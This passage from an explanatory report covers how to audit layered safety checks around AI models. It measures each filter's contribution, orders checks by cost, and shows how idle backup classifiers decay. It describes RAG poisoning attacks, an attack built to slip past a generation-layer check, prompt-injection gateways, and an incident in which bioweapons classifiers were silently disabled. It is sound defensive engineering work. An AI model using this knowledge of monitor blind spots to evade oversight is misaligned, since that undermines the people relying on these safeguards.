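3. Count the requests that each combination of layers would block. This produces a joint table for harmful requests, like the earlier one for checks A, B and C, and a second table for harmless requests.
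4. Calculate each layer's contribution from the two tables.
5. Repeat the calculation for each type of threat.
6. Remove layers from the full system, singly and in groups, and test it again.

For harmless requests, the company can run the layers in shadow mode on real traffic. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so the company usually needs a test set for those. An output classifier can only be tested on an answer, so the model must respond even to requests the input filter would have blocked. The company can do this on a private copy of the service, where nobody receives the answers.

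The model's own refusals belong in the table as another layer. If the table omits them, the company can't separate a monitor's recall on requests the model answered from its recall on requests the model would have refused anyway.

Step 5 is necessary because totals can hide a rare threat. In the 1,000-prompt example, removing check C would let through only ten more harmful prompts, or 1% of the total. But if 20 of the 1,000 prompts are about biological weapons, and those 20 include all ten that only C catches, removing C would let through half of the prompts about biological weapons.

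### Four measures of a layer's contribution

The joint table for checks A, B and C gives four different answers about how much each check contributes:

| Measure | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught alone | 700 | 800 | 600 | How many harmful prompts would this check block if it were the only one? |
| First-catch count in the order A, B, C | 700 | 150 | 10 | How many does it block in its current position? |
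| Leave-one-out contribution | 30 | 60 | 10 | How many more would get through without it? |
| Shapley value | 285 | 350 | 225 | What is its share of the credit for all 860 blocks? |

A company deciding whether to remove a check needs the leave-one-out contribution. The number a check catches on its own is more useful for judging it as a backup, since it shows what the check would catch if all the others failed. First-catch counts show how the work is currently divided, and they change if the company rearranges the checks.

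Adding layers one at a time also gives results that depend on the order. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tests guards around an AI research agent. The defense's success rate was 32.4% without guards, 45.1% with an input guard, 48.4% after adding a guard on the agent's plan, and 53.7% with the full set. The paper concludes that the input guard contributes the most, but that guard was also added first, so the plan guard could get credit only for what the input guard had missed.

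The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order, as *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) explains. For a block-if-any chain there is a shortcut. If m checks would block a prompt, each of them is equally likely to come first in a random order, so each gets 1/m of the credit. For check A, this gives

480/3 + 170/2 + 20/2 + 30 = 285

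The three checks' values always add up to the 860 prompts that the chain blocks.

If layers affect one another, the shortcut fails and the company has to test every combination. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which applies the Shapley value to investment returns, notes that n components require 2ⁿ runs, which is probably impractical for more than about ten components. A stack of seven layers would require 128 runs.

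### Why groups need testing too

Two identical layers both have a leave-one-out contribution of zero. If the company added a second copy of check A, it could remove either copy without letting more harmful prompts through, because the other would still catch the same ones. But if it removed both copies because each had scored zero, 30 more harmful prompts would get through.

The Shapley value doesn't show that the second copy is redundant either. Each copy of A would get about 198, for a total of 397, compared with 285 for A alone, even though the second copy blocks nothing new. The extra credit comes out of the shares of B and C. A company that paid its suppliers by Shapley value would therefore pay a supplier more for selling it the same filter twice.

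Partial overlap causes a milder version of the same problem. Removing A alone lets through 30 more prompts and removing B alone lets through 60 more, but removing both lets through 260 more. The other 170 are prompts that A and B both block but C misses. To find the loss from removing any group of checks, the company can add up the prompts in the joint table that only checks in that group block. If it removes one check, it should recalculate what each remaining check contributes before deciding whether to remove another.

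A layer that stops no additional attacks may still improve the system in other ways. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defense for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have planted. It combines a retriever trained to resist such documents with a filter that removes each document in turn and checks how the answer changes. The retriever alone let 7.2% of attacks succeed in the test, but the filter alone stopped them all, so the retriever added no protection there. Adding the retriever to the filter did raise two scores for how well the system ranks documents, from 0.259 to 0.314 and from 0.176 to 0.215.

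### Removing layers from the full system

A joint table can't predict the effect of a layer that changes a prompt or an answer, because without it, the other layers would check different text. The company has to run the system with and without the layer.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, tests all eight combinations of three defenses for a service that answers questions about building regulations in the United Kingdom. The attacker adds documents containing false values. The retrieval layer drops passages from documents that are not on an approved list. The graph layer deletes stored facts that contradict a table of official values. The generation layer withholds an answer if another model can't confirm it from the cited evidence. The results table shows how many questions the service answered correctly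 under attack, counting withheld answers as wrong.

| Other layers switched on | Without the retrieval layer | With the retrieval layer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 85.6% | +43.5 |
| Graph layer | 44.9% | 84.3% | +39.4 |
| Generation layer | 4.6% | 19.4% | +14.8 |
| Graph and generation layers | 6.9% | 16.7% | +9.7 |

The retrieval layer adds 44 percentage points by itself but only 10 when the other two layers are on. The generation layer causes most of that drop, because it withheld about three-quarters of all answers, including many that would have been correct. The retrieval layer's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders of adding the layers, is +27 points. The generation layer's is −52, and the graph layer's is close to zero.

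Measuring only how often attacks succeeded would miss the damage, because a withheld answer counts as a failed attack. Six of the seven defended combinations met the target for attack success set before the experiment. An audit therefore needs to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

The thesis also describes an attack designed to get past the generation layer. Testing it against the full system showed nothing about that layer, because the retrieval layer removed every planted passage first. With only the generation layer on, the service answered 17 of 213 questions under this attack, compared with five under the ordinary one. But it answered 18 under another new attack, which was aimed at the retrieval layer. The generation layer's resistance to a targeted attack therefore remained uncertain, though only the test without the retrieval layer could have measured it.

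### What "switched off" means in a cascade

Removing a layer from a block-if-any chain means passing everything it would have blocked. In an escalation cascade, the company must also decide what happens to the requests that the missing stage would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much this decision can matter in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*. They studied Barbican, a gateway their research group built to screen an AI agent's tool calls for prompt injection. Its less compute-intensive stages send uncertain inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator.

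The researchers ran the gateway on 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, and 7,453 reached the arbitrator. They then modified the arbitrator in several ways and counted how many of the gateway's final decisions changed.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, and the gateway treats its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Off, and its inputs stay unresolved, so the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
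| Off, and the gateway treats its inputs as malicious | 12 |
| On, but its verdict is always "harmless" | 140 |
| On, but its verdict is always "malicious" | 12 |

The first three rows all give results for switching off the same stage, but the largest figure is 56 times the smallest. Most of the 674 changes come from handling the arbitrator's inputs differently and would occur regardless of how good its judgments were.

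The last two rows, which isolate the effect of the arbitrator's verdicts, show that it could change the outcome for at most 152 inputs. All 152 were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than one that blocked everything it received. About 97% of the arbitrator's inputs were malicious, and strict rules prevented nearly all of its "harmless" verdicts from releasing anything.

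When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced the arbitrator with a much stronger classifier, only 16 decisions changed. Using the same classifier in an earlier stage changed 1,015. In a separate simulation built from public classifiers, the arbitrator received a balanced mix of harmful and harmless inputs and could release many of the harmless ones. Its accuracy mattered there, and removing it had about as large an effect as fixing its verdict.

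Published evaluations rarely include enough detail to tell these situations apart. The researchers examined evaluations of 19 layered defenses against prompt injection, 16 of which measured what parts of the defense contributed by removing or isolating them. None reported what share of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks, and only one fully explained what happened to a stage's inputs when that stage was removed. The researchers recommend reporting both, along with the results when the stage is set to approve every input and when it is set to reject every input.

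### What a count of zero can hide

If a test finds no harmful requests that only check C would block, such requests may still exist, and the smaller the test, the more common they could be. Suppose they make up 1% of all harmful requests. The chance that a random sample of 300 harmful requests contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a company that finds none in 300 can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

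Under the rule of three, if a layer catches nothing that the other layers miss in a test of n harmful requests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of unique catches is about 3/n. A test of 300 requests gives a limit of 1%, so a service that receives 50,000 harmful requests a year could lose up to 500 catches a year by removing that layer. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmful requests with no unique catches.

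The rule assumes that the requests are independent, but many test sets contain the same request in slightly different words. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped near-copies together, their 25,000 prompts formed 21,807 groups. When they repeated their tests by group, the effect of removing one component was no longer statistically significant.

### Labels that hide shared misses

A company might save on labeling by counting a request as harmful only if at least one layer flags it. In the 1,000-prompt example, this would remove from the test the 140 prompts that all three checks miss. Check B's measured recall would rise from 80% to 93%, and the whole chain's from 86% to 100%.

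The leave-one-out contributions would still be 30, 60 and 10, so the company could correctly compare the checks it has. But it would have no reason to look for a new kind of check, because its data would contain nothing that those checks miss.

Capture-recapture, a method for estimating animal populations, seems to offer a way to count the missing requests. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. Applied to two checks, the estimate is

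total harmful = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Check A catches 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts, check B catches 800, and 650 are caught by both. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 700 × 800 / 650, or about 862. That estimate implies that A and B together miss only about 12 prompts, but they miss 150.

The method assumes that the two catches are independent. Here, the prompts that A catches are also easier for B to catch, so the large overlap makes the catch look nearly complete. The same calculation with A and C gives 840, fewer than the 860 prompts the three checks block. The company would notice the problem from this impossible result, but not from the more believable 862. To find out what all the layers miss, people have to label a random sample of the requests that every layer passed.

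### A small audit from start to finish

Cognetti and Krishnamachari carried out most of these steps in their test of two checks around a small model. They scored the prompts and also used the output check to score all 774 responses that weren't refusals.

The scored responses included 481 to prompts that the input filter would have blocked, and 214 that would have skipped the output check because their prompts scored low. The researchers could use the stored scores to calculate the results at any combination of thresholds without running the model again. They could also calculate what the output check would catch if the input filter failed.

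To find the output check's leave-one-out contribution, the researchers recalculated the results with the check switched off and the input thresholds unchanged.

| | Without the output check | With the output check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-labeled prompts answered, of 720 | 47 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | 4 | 10 |

One of the researchers read all 13 responses that the output check blocked and judged seven harmful and six safe. By that judgment, almost half of the blocks were mistaken, though 13 responses are too few for a precise estimate.

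Leave-one-out keeps every other threshold fixed, but a company that removes a check can make the remaining checks stricter without raising the overall false-positive rate. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested this by using the input filter alone and blocking every prompt that scored at least 0.765. The filter refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same rate as the two checks together, but the share of harmful-labeled prompts answered fell from 5.6% to 4.6%. The company would have been better off without the output check, even though the check's leave-one-out contribution was positive.

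Retuning both checks together reduced the share to 3.9%, but the researchers had chosen these thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the results. They therefore also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing up to 10% of harmless prompts to be refused, and tested them on the other 40%. The best two-check policy did not use the output check. It refused 14% of harmless prompts in the second group, above the 10% limit, which shows how unreliable thresholds can be when a company sets them on a few hundred prompts.

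The audit covers one small, older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the researchers cut its answers off at 120 tokens. A more capable model might give answers that are more clearly harmful, and longer answers would give the output check more evidence. The check also read the answers without the questions. A better output check around a current model could therefore add much more.

The stored data can't show what the model's own refusals add. The model refused 12 harmful-labeled prompts that passed the input filter, but nobody knows what it would have written otherwise, or whether the output check would have blocked those answers. Measuring this requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

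### Forty security products against the same attacks

Boggs and Stolfo, working with Du, later applied their union measure to real attacks that infect a computer when its user opens a web page (*Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, 2014). For five and a half weeks, they made deliberately vulnerable computers visit links from a stream of spam emails, and the computers were infected 1,463 times.

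For each infection, the researchers saved the email, web addresses, network traffic and malicious file so they could test products that examine different material against the same attack. For example, they could test an email filter on the message and an antivirus program on the file. They counted an attack as real if a new program appeared on the computer, rather than relying on the products' verdicts.

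Many of the emails were slight variations of one another, so Boggs and colleagues grouped the attacks into 36 clusters. A product got credit for a cluster only if it raised an alert for every attack in it, since an attacker needs only one to succeed.

| Product | Clusters detected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Best antivirus program | 29 |
| Best list of malicious websites | 22 |
| Both of these together | 33 |
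| Snort, which examines network traffic | 27 |
| SpamAssassin, which examines emails | 31 |

The first two products together did about as well as they would have if their misses had been independent. Snort detected two of the three clusters that both products had missed, and SpamAssassin detected all three. An organization with the first two products could therefore have detected every cluster by adding SpamAssassin.

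The researchers also treated users as a layer. They took one email from each cluster, replaced its link with a harmless one, and sent it to ten people. Nobody clicked on the emails from 23 of the clusters, including one of the three that the antivirus program and the website list had missed.

Pairs of the more than 40 products overlapped slightly more than chance on average, and some pairs overlapped less than chance. This surprised Boggs and colleagues because most of the products were antivirus programs, which they expected to use similar techniques. But the sample was only 36 clusters. By the rule of three, a product with no unique catches among them could still be the only one to detect up to 8% of such attacks. The study also didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know whether two products would still outperform one if the two were allowed no more false alarms in total than the one.

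The average product detected 11.3 of the 36 clusters when first tested on an attack, and 27.3 after a few weeks of updates. A test using month-old attacks would therefore have greatly overstated the protection against new ones. A guard model tested on published jailbreaks could look too good for the same reason, if its developer had trained it on them. Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics* page similarly warns that the study's own data, from spring 2012, is "ill suited for testing against any current sensors."

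### What developers publish

Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models, contain some of the comparisons such an audit needs. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows the combined effect of a group of classifiers. On tests of skills such as writing code to exploit security flaws, Mythos 5 scored far above an earlier model, Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains that Fable 5's classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8.

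This is good evidence that the classifiers fire on cyber tasks. It doesn't show how many harmful requests Fable 5 would have refused without them, so it leaves open how much the classifiers and the refusals overlap.

According to the card for Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions that Anthropic's chat service adds to each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests when Anthropic tested it there. That is close to a leave-one-out test, although it covers only one layer.

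To measure everything an output classifier can catch, a developer needs a model that doesn't refuse, because the classifier can't be tested on harmful answers that refusals prevent. Developers already build such models, called helpful-only versions, by leaving out the training to refuse. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to find out whether it could run an influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short of the required ability, and the fully trained version refused the tasks.

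That experiment measured what the model could do, but a developer could also run its classifiers on the helpful-only model's answers to a set of harmful requests. Comparing the results with the normal model's refusals would show how many requests each layer alone stops, how many both stop, and how many get past both. It would also show what protection would remain if a jailbreak disabled the refusals, although the jailbreak might change the wording of the answers enough to affect the classifiers too. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on an unprotected model provide a similar baseline for their seven safeguards.

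## Putting cheap checks first

The joint table from an audit also shows which order of checks costs least to run. Swapping the checks in a block-if-any chain doesn't change which requests it blocks, so a company can choose the order purely to save money or time.

### The expected cost of a chain

A check costs something only when a request reaches it. To find the average cost per request, the company multiplies each check's cost by the share of traffic that reaches it and adds up the results. If the checks cost c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and each blocks a share b₁, b₂, b₃ of the requests it receives, then

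expected cost = c₁ + (1 − b₁)c₂ + (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)c₃ + …

*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) uses this formula for database systems that pass a stream of records through several filters. The formula also works for overlapping checks, as long as each check's block rate covers only the requests that reach it.

The check that uses the least compute shouldn't always run first. Suppose a keyword filter uses 1 unit of compute per request and blocks 1% of requests, while a guard model uses 10 units and blocks 50%, and their verdicts are independent. Running the filter first uses an average of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 units per request. Running the guard model first uses 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 units. The filter blocks so few requests that almost all of them still reach the guard model.

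For independent checks, the cheapest order is by rising cost divided by block rate. This ratio is what the company would pay per blocked request if it ran the check alone: 100 units for the keyword filter and 20 for the guard model. The proof compares neighboring checks:

1. Suppose check X costs x and blocks a share p, and check Y, which comes right after it, costs y and blocks a share q. If a share s of traffic reaches the pair, the two checks cost s(x + (1 − p)y).
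2. With Y first, they cost s(y + (1 − q)x).
3. X first is therefore cheaper exactly when py > qx, which is the same as x/p < y/q.
4. The swap doesn't affect the cost of any other check. Earlier checks receive the same traffic as before, and a share s(1 − p)(1 − q) reaches the later ones in both cases.
5. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighboring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the cost. Repeated swaps end at the order by rising ratio, so no order is cheaper.

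### Why order matters little on ordinary traffic

Suppose three independent checks cost 1, 10 and 100 units. The table shows the average cost per request when each check blocks 1% of the requests it receives, as on a fairly quiet day, and when each blocks 50%, as during a heavy attack.

| Each check blocks | Cheapest check first | Most expensive check first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108.9 | 110.9 |
| 50% | 31 | 105.25 |

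A request that passes all three checks costs 111 units in any order, because every check has to run. On the quiet day 97% of requests pass all three, so the order can affect the cost of only the other 3%. During the attack only one request in eight passes all three, and the best order costs less than a third as much as the worst.

Changing the order of the checks can save even less on real traffic. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow-mode test, and in a chain that blocked requests at that rate, the order would affect the cost of one request in 2,000. The order hardly changes a company's costs outside an attack, so the company can choose the one that would be cheapest during an attack.

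Moving a resource-intensive check to the end may save little. On the quiet day, the 100-unit check still examines 98% of requests from last place and accounts for 98 of the 108.9 units. The company would use those 98 units even if the check were a dominated layer.

Larger savings require a check that can clear requests without sending them to later checks. If the cheapest check costs 1 unit per request, examines every request, and escalates 5% of them to the most expensive check, which costs 100 units, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per request. However, the second check never sees the harmful requests that the first one clears, so the system's recall can't exceed the first check's.

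### Ordering checks that overlap

The ratio rule can fail badly when checks block the same requests. Babu and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten filters that take equally long to run. The filters receive whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Nine identical filters block the numbers from 50 to 100, which is 51% of them, and the tenth blocks the other 49%. The rule puts the nine identical filters first because they have the highest block rate, but after the first one runs, the other eight block nothing. Each number goes through 5.4 filters on average. Moving the tenth filter to second place cuts that to 1.5.

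The greedy rule avoids this mistake by measuring block rates on what is left. The company first picks the check that blocks the most requests per unit of cost, then compares the remaining checks on only the requests that this one passes, and so on. Suppose that in the 1,000-prompt example check C costs 1 unit, A costs 10 and B costs 100:

1. On all 1,000 prompts, C blocks 600 per unit of cost, A blocks 70 and B blocks 8. C goes first.
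2. Of the 400 prompts that C passes, A would block 200 and B would block 230. That is 20 per unit of cost for A and 2.3 for B, so A goes second.
3. B goes last and examines the remaining 200 prompts.

This order costs 25,000 units for the whole set. Running B first, then A and C, would cost 102,150.

Babu and colleagues show that the greedy order never costs more than four times as much as the best one. Their proof uses the fact that ordering filters is equivalent to a mathematical problem called pipelined set cover, the subject of Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2004), in *The Pipelined Set Cover Problem*. For checks of equal cost, Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002), in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, give a short proof that counts the verdicts spent on requests that some check will eventually block:

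1. Suppose R of these requests remain, and the next check in the greedy order blocks X of them. This step takes R verdicts. Divide them equally among the X blocked requests, so that each has a charge of R/X.
2. No other check could block more than X of the R requests, because the greedy rule would have picked it instead.
3. Any order, including the best one, therefore leaves at least half of the R requests unblocked after R/(2X) checks.
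4. Draw the greedy charges as a bar chart with one bar per request. Draw another chart showing how many checks each request goes through in the best order. Step 3 ensures that the greedy chart, shrunk to half its height and half its width, fits inside the other. The shrunken chart has a quarter of the original area, so the greedy total is at most four times the best.

Feige and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing any factor below four is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large numbers of checks. But typical results are much better than the guarantee. Babu and colleagues report a limit of 2.35 for 20 filters, and their greedy method usually found the best order in experiments. Requests that pass every check also take the same amount of work in any order, which reduces the difference between orders on ordinary traffic.

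The greedy rule can put a redundant layer first. In a case adapted from Feige and colleagues, eight checks that cost the same to run face 11 harmful requests. Check U blocks requests 1 to 4. Four other checks each block one of those requests and one of requests 5 to 8, and three more each block one of requests 9 to 11. The greedy order starts with U and takes 39 verdicts to block all 11 requests. Running the four checks that block two requests each, then the three that block one, takes 38 and leaves nothing for U to block. In the greedy order, U is the first to block four requests, more than any other check, yet the company could remove it without letting any of these requests through.

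Most AI services have few enough checks to compare every possible order instead of using the greedy rule. Seven checks can run in 5,040 orders, and a program can quickly calculate each order's cost from the joint table.

### What real checks cost

The check that costs the least money may not be the fastest. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-stage prompt filter called GuardChain. Its stages are, in order, a list of text patterns, a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a small language model that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The classifier blocks or clears most prompts and sends those with scores near the middle of its range to the language model.

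| Test prompts | Average delay, GPU model alone | Average delay, three stages | Share reaching the GPU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from familiar sources | 24.3 ms | 32.8 ms | 1.9% |
| The same prompts, disguised with altered characters | 24.3 ms | 39.0 ms | 3.8% |
| Attacks from new sources | 24.3 ms | 42.8 ms | 20.3% |

The GPU model alone was faster in every test. Majhi and colleagues estimate that it costs $6.80 per million requests, compared with $2.77 for the classifier, but the classifier takes about twice as long. A company that wants to save money would therefore run the classifier first, while one that wants to reduce delay might skip it. A simpler classifier would suit both, since it took 3.4 milliseconds, cost $0.17 per million requests and was almost as accurate on familiar attacks. The researchers timed one prompt at a time, but a busy service can process many together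 on a GPU, which would lower the GPU model's cost.

The text patterns saved time but reduced accuracy. On familiar attacks, they blocked 18% of prompts and cut the average delay to 32 milliseconds, from 49 for the classifier alone. The expected-cost formula predicts about 41, so the patterns probably caught longer prompts, which take the classifier more time. But F1, which combines recall and precision, fell from 96.8 to 90.9. Adding a filter that only blocks can't make a system miss more attacks, so F1 probably fell because the patterns also matched harmless prompts.

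The formula also corrects one of the cost estimates. For attacks from new sources, Majhi and colleagues put the cost of the three stages at $3.58 per million requests. That figure matches a calculation that charges each prompt only for the stage that decided it. Prompts that reach the GPU model have already been through the classifier, so the cost is 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80, or about $4.15. That is still less than $6.80, but the three stages missed 60% of these attacks and the GPU model alone missed 2.5%. (The GPU model may have had an advantage, because the researchers used the same trained version in all three tests, and its training data may have included prompts from the "new" sources.)

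Checks that make the protected model write more text are the most expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the cost of 11 defenses on ordinary user questions. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defense | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time (no defense = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood filter on the prompt | 77 | 544 | 1.08 |
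| Llama Guard on the answer | 789 | 502 | 0.99 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 624 | 560 | 1.12 |
| Model analyzes the user's intention before answering | 579 | 634 | 1.32 |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 6.02 |

Llama Guard added more than 700 input tokens but no measurable delay, because a model processes input much faster than it generates output. SmoothLLM, a perturbation check, took six times as long as no defense because the model has to generate several answers to each prompt. A prompt check that runs before SmoothLLM saves about six answers' worth of computation each time it blocks a prompt.

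Both ordering rules are limited because they count mistaken blocks as well as correct ones. The likelihood filter rejected about 43% of harmless questions from the same collection, yet the rules would put it near the front of a chain because it uses little computation and blocks often. That position may minimize computation, but the calculation doesn't show that the filter is worth having. Its average output didn't fall despite these rejections, which suggests that the measurements leave out the computation a service would save by blocking early.

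### Waiting for the answer

The company can reorder the prompt checks or the output checks within each group, but it can't run an output check until the model has written something.

Generating the answer often takes more compute than any other step, which is a strong reason to check the prompt first. Suppose generating an answer takes 1,000 units of compute, and a prompt check takes 10 and blocks 2% of requests. Running the check before the model takes 10 + 0.98 × 1,000 = 990 units per request on average, while running it afterward takes 1,010.

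Even a dominated layer can save money this way. If the output classifier would have blocked the same 2% of requests, the prompt check adds no protection, but it still lowers the average cost from 1,000 units to 990, not counting savings on the classifier. An early check lowers the total cost when its block rate multiplied by the cost of everything after it exceeds its own cost. At a block rate of 0.05%, this check would cost 10 units per request and save half a unit.

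### Running checks side by side

A company can reduce delay by running several checks at the same time. If three prompt checks take 40 milliseconds each, a harmless request waits 120 milliseconds when they run in sequence and 40 when they run in parallel. But the company then pays for all three checks on every request, including those that one check would have blocked.

Liu (2026) points out in *The Alignment Tax* that running checks in sequence never takes more compute than running them all in parallel. In Liu's tests of checks that detect when a language model is unsure of an answer, 57% of questions needed only the first check, which took no extra compute. But that check could clear questions as well as flag them. In a chain that blocks a request if any check flags it, only a flag ends the sequence early, so most requests still go through every check.

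On ordinary traffic, running checks in parallel takes only slightly more computation than running them in sequence. If each of three checks uses 40 units of computation and blocks 1% of what it receives, a request uses an average of 118.8 units in sequence and 120 in parallel. Running them in parallel thus takes 1% more computation, but users wait a third as long. If each check blocks half of what it receives during an attack, the sequence uses only 70 units per request, so the company might switch to running the checks in sequence when an attack begins.

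If the company runs the checks in parallel and lets every one finish, its logs will also contain each check's result on every request. It can then build the joint table without a separate test.

### Keeping the order up to date

The most efficient order of checks can change when attackers switch methods, prompts get longer or a server slows down. In GuardChain, attacks from new sources were about ten times as likely to reach the GPU model as those from familiar sources.

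Babu and colleagues designed a system that adjusts to such changes while it runs. When a filter blocks a record, the system sometimes sends the record through the remaining filters anyway and logs which would also have blocked it. It keeps a sample of recent results and reorders the filters when the current order no longer follows the greedy rule. To avoid switching back and forth between two nearly equal orders, it can wait to reorder until the difference exceeds a set margin.

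The extra verdicts take computation, so Babu and colleagues also tried versions that need less of it. One compares only neighboring filters and needs at most one extra verdict per sampled record, but it can get stuck in an order that takes many times more computation than the greedy one.

This kind of sampling would let a company with AI safety checks keep most of the joint table current, but not the count of harmful requests that every check misses.

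### What reordering does to the logs

Moving a cheap, broad check earlier reduces the first-catch counts of the checks after it without making them less useful. In the 1,000-prompt example, moving C from last place to first cuts B's count from 150 to 60.

B still has the largest leave-one-out contribution of the three checks, but it looks like the obvious one to remove because it then has the lowest count and takes the most resources to run.

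The company should record the date of every reordering alongside the counts. Otherwise, an engineer who sees B's count fall from 150 to 60 can't tell whether B has stopped working properly or someone moved C.

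## What happens to a check that is never used, and what to do with it

A company may keep a check that catches nothing as a backup in case another layer fails. The backup is useful only if it still works when that happens, and ordinary operation doesn't show whether it does. If the check breaks while the other layer is still working, the service blocks the same harmful requests as before.

### How an idle check decays

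Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes the same problem in industrial plants and ships. When a system has several defenses against one accident, breaching one of them has no immediate, visible effect. Workers who skip an inspection, for example, save time and nothing goes wrong, so they have little reason to stop skipping it. Rasmussen argues that when pressure to cut costs dominates, such defenses are likely to degenerate over time.

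The danger of a shortcut depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defenses. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Excess cargo and passengers had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a transfer to a different port had changed how the crew docked. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and at different times, and none of them could see the state of all the defenses.

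Rasmussen's evidence comes mostly from accident investigations, which can show how defenses decayed in systems that failed but not how often defenses decay in general.

An AI classifier can stop working even though its weights stay the same, because the system around it changes. A new model may write answers in a format the classifier has never processed, and a probe trained on the old model's activations may produce meaningless scores when applied to the new model. An engineer may turn the check off on one route into the service to save computation. As long as the earlier layers work, none of these changes lets a harmful request through.

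In the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, one layer hid a fault in another. The machine's software contained the same error that investigators later linked to patients' deaths in Tyler, Texas. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state, limited the consequences.

According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the manufacturer relied more on the computer in its next machine, the Therac-25, and decided not to duplicate all the existing interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six known accidents in which the new machine gave massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The manufacturer's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 reused routines from the Therac-20. The reuse was discovered only after someone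 found a related bug in the Therac-20.

The Therac-20's record was evidence about its software and interlocks together, not about the software alone. Similarly, a model that has caused no trouble behind a strict input filter may not be good at refusing harmful requests. The case is also a reason to investigate whenever a backup check that rarely triggers does so. If an output classifier blocks its first answer in months, the earlier layers have missed something and may have been missing it for some time.

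A backup can also share a fault with what it backs up. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. One software error could then disable both.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

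Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but it depends on how well one model screened the messages. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

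### Learning only from what earlier layers pass

An idle check can also get worse when developers try to improve it. They often tune a classifier on labeled examples from real traffic, but a classifier behind other layers receives only the requests those layers pass. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A common example is bail, where a court can observe whether defendants return for trial only if the judge releases them.

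In the 1,000-prompt example, an engineer who measured check C only on the 150 harmful prompts that get past A and B would find a recall of 7% instead of 60%. Suppose that 99,000 harmless requests also reach C and that it wrongly blocks 1% of them:

| | Harmful requests blocked by C | Harmless requests blocked by C | Share of C's blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B working | 10 | 990 | 1% |
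| A and B both down | 600 | 990 | 38% |

When A and B are working, 99 of every 100 of C's blocks are mistakes, so the engineer might reasonably make C less strict. But C would then catch less if A and B went down.

Retraining carries a similar risk. If developers retrain C only on the 150 prompts that reach it, C may improve on those and get worse on the 590 it shares with A or B. Nobody would notice the loss, because A and B would still block all 590.

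A company can test a later check by storing the requests its earlier layers blocked, having people label a random sample, and running the check on that sample. A court has no similar option, because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The company's stored requests will still lack the longer conversations that the check would face if the front layer failed, since a user whose first message is blocked may never send the fourth or fifth.

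### When the front layer changes

Whether a layer is dominated depends on how the other layers are currently set up. In the 1,000-prompt example, removing A would triple C's leave-one-out contribution.

Companies also loosen filters without removing them. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless and low-risk requests that are close to harmful ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Narrowing the margin reduces false alarms, but it also sends later layers requests they have never had to judge in deployment. The company should test those layers on these requests before it changes the margin.

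A replacement filter can have higher recall than the old one and still miss a type of attack that the old one caught. A later check may then be the only protection against that attack. The company can find such gaps before the switch by running both filters on the same requests.

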